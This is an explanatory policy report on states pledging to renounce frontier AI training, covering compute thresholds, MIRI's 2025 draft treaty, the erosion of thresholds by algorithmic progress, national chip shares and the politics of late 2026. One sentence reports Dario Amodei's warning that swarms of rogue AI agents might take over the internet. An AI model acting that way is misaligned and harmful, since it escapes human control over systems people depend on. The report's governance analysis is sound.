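# Renouncing Frontier AI Development as a Condition of Joining an International Regime

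## What it would mean for a state to renounce frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, usually those that took the most computation to train. Several proposals for governing it internationally call for some or all states not to build such models. A state that agreed would make a renunciation pledge, a binding promise not to develop frontier AI or let others do so where it has authority. The second part matters because companies, not governments, train most of these models. In return, the state might receive advanced chips, access to other countries' models, or protection.

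No regime of this kind exists as of December 2026. Any account of how one would work rests on draft texts, export rules that attach conditions to chips, calculations about hardware, and analogies with older bargains over nuclear weapons and missiles. The analogies are imperfect, but in those cases states did promise to give up a dangerous technology, and other states had to decide whether to believe them.

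### From chips to a working model

Developers train large models on chips that carry out many multiplications in parallel. Analysts often use the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, as a yardstick and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" according to their performance. A data centre houses thousands of such chips, supplies them with electricity and cooling, and links them with fast cables so that they can work together on one problem.

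During a training run, the chips process a huge body of text, computer code and often images. They gradually adjust the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. For the largest models this takes weeks or months. Further rounds of training usually follow, for instance on tasks whose answers a computer can check. After that the developer can run the model without changing its weights, which is called inference and happens every time a chatbot answers a question.

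Training a model takes far more computation than generating one reply with it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data, while inference (running the trained model) takes about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, while a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14, thirty billion times fewer. With enough users, inference can still occupy more chips than training did. The same chips can do either job, which will make a pledge hard to verify.

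Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It has become the usual measure for rules about frontier AI, partly because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can also calculate the compute of a planned training run before there is a model to test, and an outsider can estimate an upper limit on it by counting chips. A rule can therefore set a compute threshold above which a ban or a duty to report applies, as a 2025 draft agreement to halt superintelligence does.

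Compute is only an indirect measure of capability. Better training methods get the same performance from fewer operations, and a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, so a compute threshold that covers every dangerous model today may miss some in a few years.

The time that a training run takes follows from a short formula:

training time = FLOP / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

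Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. A data centre with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation therefore performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^18, operations per second. It reaches 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days, and 10^26 FLOP in 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

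Training time falls in proportion to the number of chips, as long as utilisation holds up. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100s and nearly eight years on 1,000, although 1,000 can reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. The choice of threshold therefore also determines how long an inspector has to notice a violation. If a state uses 10,000 chips, the inspector has more than nine months under a ban at 10^26 FLOP, but only about three days under a ban at 10^24.

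### Who gives up what, and for what

Proposals differ most in which states would have to stop. Under a one-sided pledge, only states without frontier AI renounce it, while the states that have it continue developing it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly this way, since most of its parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. Many states could sign such a pledge and lose little immediately, because they do not have frontier AI and may never be able to afford it. In the long term, however, they would depend on the states that do have it. A one-sided pledge also would not limit competition among the leading states, which produce the most capable models.

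A universal pledge would also bind the states that lead in AI. The nearest current example comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look*, its newer essay recommends a deal among all major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Companies in several countries would keep building larger models, but slowly, and would open everything except the weights to outside scrutiny. The deal would slow frontier development rather than end it, but it resembles a universal pledge more than a one-sided one because it would bind the states with the most to lose from it.

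Under a tiered pledge, each state accepts the limits set for its category. States with leading laboratories might accept inspections and a high ceiling on training compute, while states with a few data centres accept a much lower ceiling and states with almost no chips promise only to report large purchases. Tiers fit the uneven distribution of chips better than a single rule would, but they also give every government a reason to argue about its category.

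A refusal to sell chips to a country differs from renunciation by that country, even where it has the same effect on what the country can train. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China has promised nothing in exchange. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that few orders had come in because Chinese firms were trying to build up their own supply. Bessent thought those firms were many years behind. Still, a country under restrictions has a strong incentive to catch up and no duty to admit inspectors, whereas a pledge would at least give other states a written commitment to hold it to.

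In return for its pledge, a state can receive access, protection or the same restraint by others. An access-for-restraint bargain gives it chips, rented computing power, use of frontier models over the internet, or a share of the income from those models. Protection would take the form of a security assurance, in which stronger states promise either to refrain from attacking the pledging state or to help it if someone else attacks. For AI, that might include help against cyberattacks. If the return is restraint by others, each state stops because its rivals also stop, and none has to give the others anything more.

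The form of the pledge limits what a state can receive in return for renouncing frontier AI. Under a one-sided pledge, the leading states keep building, so the return has to be access or protection rather than their restraint. If the pledge is universal, mutual restraint can be enough, at least among the leading states.

Each benefit a state might receive in return for renouncing frontier AI also has a weakness. A supplier can cut off rented computing or a model it hosts, which gives it leverage over the recipient. Chips already delivered, however, stay with the recipient, which can use them to train models. The only real test of a security assurance is a crisis, which may come long after the state has dismantled what it gave up. Restraint by other states is valuable only if the renouncing state can check that they are keeping to it.

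### The politics of late 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. He warned that swarms of rogue AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slowdown within nine hours.

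The CEOs of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in AI development, but their firm commitments were smaller. Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would also let evaluators in (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Neither company named a model size it would not train.

Discussion moved to the United Nations later that month. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises the week for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. US President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme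 to govern AI.

Trump then received Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments set up a channel for talks on the risks and benefits of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But Trump did not want to go much further, telling reporters on 26 September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because that would make it harder for American companies to outdo Chinese ones (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

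That same day, 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a deliberately light document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *特朗普泼脏水* (2026), the companies are also to meet regularly to work out good safety practice, but the text does not specify how often.

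The accord is voluntary, binds no state, and covers how companies supervise their systems, not how large a model they may train. It therefore offers very little precedent for a renunciation pledge, except perhaps the idea of outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

China is more supportive of international rules, at least in words. According to 凤凰网, its foreign ministry wants a global framework with the United Nations as the main channel, and doubts that individual countries or companies can produce a workable answer alone. This falls well short of an offer to stop training.

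By November the dialogue between the two governments had a clearer agenda, which included exchanging testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue contained no commitment to slow development. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This restricts one use of AI but does not limit which models either country can build. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December. As of early December, no treaty limits the training of AI models anywhere.

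### Why willingness is not enough

Some governments do not want to restrain AI development, and the Trump administration is plainly one of them. But restraint has some support even in the United States, where 55% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by KSL said it would be good to slow AI development. Much of the opposition concerns competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, saying the country would "lose the race", and Amodei limited his own proposal for a similar reason. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise overtake them.

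This is a problem of credibility, and it can block a deal between governments that both want one. Suppose, for illustration, that two states each assign a value of 3 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a race between both, and 0 to holding back alone. Each state then prefers mutual restraint even to winning. If one state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to it and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is the better choice only if p is above one half. If being left behind is a disaster, worth −3 instead of 0, p has to be above 0.8. Both states are as willing as before, but each needs more trust in the other or better evidence that it will hold back.

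Inspection could help with both parts of that calculation. It gives each side grounds for a higher p, and if it catches a violation early, the state that held back has lost less ground. How much inspection can help depends on the hardware. A state that has renounced training might keep 10,000 H100s to run permitted models for its hospitals and ministries. These chips are dual-use compute, and by the formula above they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days if the government changed its mind. By counting the chips, an inspector could work out what the state was capable of, but not how it had used them the week before.

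The pledging state also has to trust its partners. In mid-November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. China had given up nothing for that access and could fall back on its own chip industry. A state that had given up its AI programme in exchange for rented computing would have much less to fall back on.

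## The 2025 draft agreement to halt superintelligence: defining what is forbidden

A state that renounces frontier AI and the states that will judge its conduct need the same exact definition of what is forbidden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one detailed attempt to provide it, with fifteen draft treaty articles and a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. No government has adopted the draft, which proposes a universal pledge led by the United States and China and eventually open to all states.

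The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that, so most of the text restricts earlier steps that an inspector can observe. If a developer breaks those restrictions without authorisation, the other parties may presume that it was trying to build superintelligence, without having to prove intent.

### What the draft forbids

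The draft agreement mainly restricts training compute. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute beforehand, and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Models that predate the agreement have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, because many of them have already passed 10^24. The agreement's technical body can make exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

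A second restriction requires any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The draft also restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or far cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which must stop. States could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

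### How low the limits are

At the speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second (16 × 10^15 × 0.4). They reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which H100s do twice as fast. Under either set of assumptions, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could reach the level at which the draft requires approval within three weeks, but would need years to reach the level it bans.

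The ban's threshold is low compared with the models of 2025 and with existing law. The table combines figures from Scher and colleagues with figures from another MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are third-party estimates.

| Model or rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the draft's ban |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Chinese, 2025) | about 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
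| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| EU AI Act: safety evaluations required | 10^25 | 10 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66 |
| California's SB 53: transparency and incident reports required | 10^26 | 100 |

A US executive order also used 10^26 FLOP as its general reporting threshold from October 2023 until January 2025. These rules require developers to test, report or disclose, but don't forbid them to train any model. A badly chosen threshold therefore causes some extra paperwork or lets a model escape scrutiny, whereas in the draft agreement the threshold determines whether a model may exist at all.

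Scher and colleagues write that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They set the ban below the level at which they expected models trained with the methods of the time to be dangerous, to leave some margin for better methods. Arms control offers precedents for a cap below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its parties to scrap dozens of large warships.

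### Why 10^24 FLOP would not keep its meaning

Scher and colleagues also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison shows a weakness in their own cap, because the capability a developer gets from 10^24 FLOP rises as training methods and data improve, while a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy.

How fast it rises is very uncertain. The draft's commentary uses a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A month after the draft was published, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated a fall of about 60-fold, based on the model trained with the least compute to reach each of a series of benchmark scores. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the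 rate is between twofold and fiftyfold (*The least understood driver of AI progress*). Newer work has not narrowed this range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, late October 2026) finds that sources still disagree by an order of magnitude.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what once took g³ × 10^24 FLOP. To keep the same capability out of reach, the ban's threshold would have to fall to 10^24 / g³ FLOP. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach that lower threshold.

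| Yearly improvement | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Ban needed to hold capability constant | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 18 months |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 10× | 10^27 | 10^21 | 1.8 days |
| 50× | 1.25 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^18 | 21 minutes |

If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the ban's threshold would have to fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft now begins to require approval, and an unmonitored cluster could exceed it in a weekend. The first row is the rate that Rahman assumed for a world under the agreement, after corresponding with its authors. They expect the research limits to slow progress a great deal without stopping it. If they are right, the compute ban could last for some years with occasional adjustment, but if the research limits fail, the rest of the agreement probably will too.

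However, a cap on compute may slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, its advantage over an older design grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would miss many of the gains that researchers have measured on ever larger models. Discovery might also slow, since a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate (Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*).

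This is encouraging for the draft, but the evidence is limited. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about modern models rest on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in the year before its February article without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is the likelier explanation. A ban on large runs would do less to stop that kind of progress.

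### Other ways past the number

Developers can also add capability outside the initial large training run, and the draft deals with some of these methods better than others.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights towards whatever worked. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less total training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI relied more on this later-stage training. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and it names reinforcement learning as one such process. But much of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference, used to generate the attempts, and the definition does not settle whether this counts. The limits also apply to each run separately, and no clause adds up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series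 of runs above 10^22 FLOP, but they would never see smaller ones.

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, usually for a narrower purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For DeepSeek-R1, 1% would be 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the developer would need approval, but not for a job a quarter of that size. The draft therefore prevents large changes to old models and allows small ones, which is roughly its intended effect. It accepts that nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

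Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, is harder to cover. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance using 3% of its training compute. The draft counts the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train the large one. Above 10^22 FLOP, the list of approved techniques partly closes this gap because it also covers methods of generating data. Below that level, a developer could distil freely from any of the dozens of existing large models.

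The draft places almost no limits on using more inference. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best, without changing its parameters. The draft's research limits would cover work on better ways of doing this, but not the use of known ones. Existing law has the same gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the compute thresholds it reviewed attaches any duty to inference. The drafters left inference out deliberately because they want people to go on using today's models. In a later paper, *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, one of the drafters, accepts that inference might need monitoring if it could raise models to dangerous levels, although large amounts of it might be feasible only in data centres that inspectors already watch.

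A developer might also spread one training run over many small sites. Rahman finds that sites below the 16-H100 limit could together exceed the ban's threshold, and recommends limiting their memory as well as their speed. On paper, the draft already forbids this, since it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are. It also now includes a memory limit, which an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, lacked. The difficulty is finding the sites, which is closer to the problem inspectors faced in South Africa than to a problem of definition.

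### The case against compute thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made the best-known argument against such rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Most of the gaps above support her argument. A small model trained on good data and given ample compute at inference can be more dangerous than a large, poorly trained one.

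Defenders usually answer that a threshold is only a first filter. *Beyond Training* calls it a useful "pre-screen" for models that may be highly capable, to be followed by other checks after training. This is a good defence of the European and Californian rules, but it works less well for a ban, because a forbidden model never reaches those checks and a dangerous model below the threshold may not get them either.

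Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict it before training, so they limit compute instead. They accept that a low threshold will block some harmless models, and think this is better than allowing one catastrophic model. This argument depends heavily on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. A government that sees the danger as remote will find a ban at 10^24 FLOP absurdly excessive, and no choice of threshold can settle that disagreement.

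The authors call their numbers guesses and write that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. The limit of 16 H100s might have to drop to eight, although they expect even 16 to be hard to enforce. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here. The agreement also assumes that capable models will continue to need a lot of compute to train, and the authors saw early signs in 2025 that this was changing.

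The draft permits inference partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption soon became dated, and by October 2026, according to Tadepalli, AI companies were reporting faster research from using their own models. If permitted models can find better training methods, they can weaken the threshold even while running in monitored data centres. The draft's research limits would still forbid such work, but Barnett concedes that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI does the research.

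In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress accelerated with no additional chips or human researchers. His model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold progress back, and the draft agreement would create that shortage. The result therefore shows that fixing the number of chips may not be enough, but not that a training ban would fail.

### Four ways to define the activity

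A pledge could define frontier AI development by the compute it uses, what the resulting model can do, the chips a state possesses or the research it conducts. A compute limit leaves a state free to use its chips for anything other than frontier development, but to check compliance an inspector has to know what happened inside the data centre (discussed later, under verification).

Tested capability is closest to what governments fear. A pledge could forbid any model that, say, gives expert-level help with biological weapons, however little compute went into it. This definition would not weaken as methods improved. Its great weakness is that the test requires a finished model. If the model fails the test, the state already possesses the forbidden thing, and Barnett argues that the state could not prove to others that it had deleted every copy. He adds that benchmarks often miss important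 abilities, which makes it hard to turn a score into a clear red line. The draft therefore uses tests in a supporting role, with officials examining the models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to learn whether the thresholds should change.

Possession of chips is easier to observe than their use. A state without large clusters cannot conduct a large training run, and would have to acquire the hardware before it could break its promise. Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy their AI chips and dismantle the industry that makes them. They estimated that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected the idea because the same chips run useful models, and settled for monitoring large clusters. Giving up chips could make more sense for a state that has few, particularly if a partner offered it reliable remote access.

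A definition based on research addresses the cause of the erosion, but it is the vaguest of the four. Governments could argue for years about whether a paper would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce compute, whereas they can agree on whether a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Enforcement would mean interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. MIRI's researchers think this might be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They admit that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

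The draft combines all four measures, and it needs to. The chip limit slows secret training, and the research limits are meant to keep it from getting faster. Officials can use testing to learn when the compute threshold has become too high. A pledge that kept only the threshold would be much simpler to negotiate, but by most of the estimates above it would be out of date within a few years.

### A fixed limit or a moving one

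The draft allows officials to lower its thresholds over time. The head of its technical body can change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. This arrangement is meant to prevent either country from loosening the rules alone, but it also lets either block a lasting reduction. In a deadlock the old threshold stands, and it permits more capable models every year. A treaty could instead lower the threshold by a factor of three each year unless both governments agreed to stop. That would be needlessly strict if the research limits worked, and eventually the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as well.

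A limit could instead rise with the frontier, for instance by allowing pledging states a fixed fraction of the compute used in the world's largest training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute behind notable models. A limit that started at 10^24 FLOP and grew at that rate would reach 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, slightly more than GPT-5 used. By Epoch AI's best guess, a limit meant to hold capability constant would have to fall to 10^21 FLOP over the same period. The rising limit would then be almost 70,000 times the falling one.

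The limits differ because they serve different purposes. If some models are too dangerous for anyone to build, the limit on training compute has to fall as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. If the aim is only to preserve the lead of certain states, the limit can rise with the frontier, and governments that dislike permanent inferiority might accept it more readily. A rising limit makes little sense in a universal pledge, where no one is supposed to advance the frontier. It also requires the leading developers to disclose their training compute, and the public has only an estimate for GPT-5.

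A fixed compute threshold would erode faster under a one-sided pledge than under the draft agreement, which also limits research in the leading states, where most of the relevant researchers work. If those states keep developing frontier AI and some of their methods become public, a country that has renounced it will be able to do more each year with the compute it is still allowed, even if it follows every rule and employs no AI researchers. To hold that country's capability constant, its partners would have to keep lowering its limit while their own models continued to improve.

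## Which states have frontier AI capacity to give up

A renunciation pledge has an effect only if the state could otherwise train a frontier model, let a foreign company train one on its territory, or gain one of those abilities later. In 2026 the United States and China can clearly train frontier models, but it is doubtful whether any other state can do so alone.

### Where the computing power is

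*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which calls for mid-sized states to build frontier AI together, puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. These shares come from Epoch AI's database of large chip clusters as of May 2025, which misses a great deal of compute. The paper's chart shows about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million by December. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in this kind of cluster data as lower bounds.

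Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records and China's own chip production. By that estimate, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about the continent's future in AI, puts Europe's share at roughly 5%.

China's share is the least certain. Europe 2031 puts it at 11.5% measured by electrical power but only about 5% measured in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, had reached the country illegally by the end of 2025. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for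 the world.

These shares are by location, but a pledge also depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of it is outside the United States. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates what a country's companies do from what happens on its soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, and Vietnam hosts four activities. Neither a company's nationality nor the location of its activities is enough to show that the government has control.

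### What else a frontier developer needs

Among the five American developers that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceXAI used the least compute at the end of 2025, about 615,000 H100-equivalents. Europe has about 850,000, or 5% of the world's stock, so one developer of that size would use most of its AI chips. OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts (GW), as much as 1.5 million American homes.

A government could pay for one very large training run and still fall behind within a year, because staying at the frontier costs far more than a single run. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, but OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. About half of its compute in 2025 served users, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

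Researchers are spread more widely than chips. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates how many researchers those countries have, because it includes people who left long ago. Abecassis and colleagues assume that enough money and an attractive project would bring many of them home.

Few states have a developer that has already trained a large model. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These figures come from a selective database, and a model counts for every country where one of its authors works. Compute is even more concentrated, and the writer Dror Poleg finds that American and Chinese models account for nearly all the estimated training compute in the same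 database.

If the compute threshold is low, many more states have something to give up. A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), so one of 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's draft agreement begins its ban, might cost a few million. Dozens of governments could afford that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers. The larger version of the model, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Switzerland would therefore have to give up training models of a size it has already trained under the draft agreement, but would lose very little under a pledge that covered only the frontier.

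### The United States and China

In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capability, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were slightly behind. China's strongest models include Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai.

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but its lead in released models is only a few months. China might struggle to stay this close. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

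If the United States pledged alone, it would give up a very profitable industry. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, but Chinese developers would probably take the lead within a year, so the world would gain little except a delay. If China pledged alone, American companies would lose their closest competitor, and American politicians would lose their main argument against slowing down. Other countries would lose their source of the best downloadable models. A joint pledge would cover about 82% of the world's compute and almost all frontier training, far more than all other states combined.

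### States with a developer or a large building programme

Nine other states have a notable AI developer, although none of these developers is known to match the leading American or Chinese companies. The table lists one developer for each state, along with the AI data centres that Europe 2031 forecasts or reports as announced.

| State | Developer and models | Planned AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
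| France | Mistral (Mistral Large) | about 8 GW by 2031 |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, American-owned (Gemini) | at least one site above 0.5 GW |
| South Korea | LG AI Research (EXAONE) | 4 GW |
| Japan | Preferred Networks (PLaMo) | sites of several hundred megawatts |
| Canada | Cohere (Command) | 3.6 GW |
| Israel | AI21 Labs (Jamba) | none listed |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon) | 5 GW |
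| Saudi Arabia | Humain (ALLaM) | 3.5 GW |
| India | Sarvam AI (Sarvam) | 5 GW |

The current model from France's Mistral is Mistral Large 4, which is open-weight. Digital Matters' *Mistral Large 4 vs Kimi K3 vs Qwen3.8* (2026) compares it with two Chinese models. A pledge by the United Kingdom could bind DeepMind's researchers in London, but not Google's data centres in other countries. Gulf states could bind the data centres on their own territory, but much of the planned capacity there is for American companies, whose researchers abroad would not be bound.

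As announced, several of these programmes are larger than everything OpenAI was running at the end of 2025. Some will never be built, and the rest will spend much of their time on inference for ordinary customers, but they could still make large training runs possible. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If the chips only match an H100 and run at 40% utilisation, a single site could match GPT-5's estimated training compute in 19 days. However, all five together might hold fewer H100-equivalents than SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. Europe could soon build a model as capable as the leading ones of 2025, but that is far short of keeping up with the frontier in 2028.

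What these states would lose by pledging depends on whether they could ever close that gap. Abecassis and colleagues think they could, by pooling chips, data and researchers and by betting on neglected methods. The group argues that a state that can neither train its own models nor get the hardware to do so must choose between depending on foreign AI and being weak without it. On this view, a state that pledges gives up its only good way to avoid that choice.

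An essay from the research group Forethought advises middle powers against trying to catch up with the United States, which looks very hard. It recommends that they bargain for access instead, by hosting data centres, buying shares in AI companies and supporting American foreign policy. If that is right, they would lose little by renouncing frontier AI, and might as well ask for something in return. The figures support Forethought's view for any one country, but less clearly for a large coalition. A pledge from all nine would at least spare the United States and China a third competitor.

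### States that control a step in chip-making

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Japan supplies materials and equipment, and South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI tracks this memory as one of three critical chip components. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could drop to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

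A renunciation pledge would not reduce the power that Taiwan and the Netherlands have over the chip supply chain. Taiwan could promise never to train a large model and still make nearly all the chips that other countries use to train theirs. Taiwan would give up very little, so other countries would gain very little from the promise. They want Taiwan and the Netherlands to make a promise about exports, for instance to stop supplying any state that breaks its own pledge, and a regime would have to negotiate that separately.

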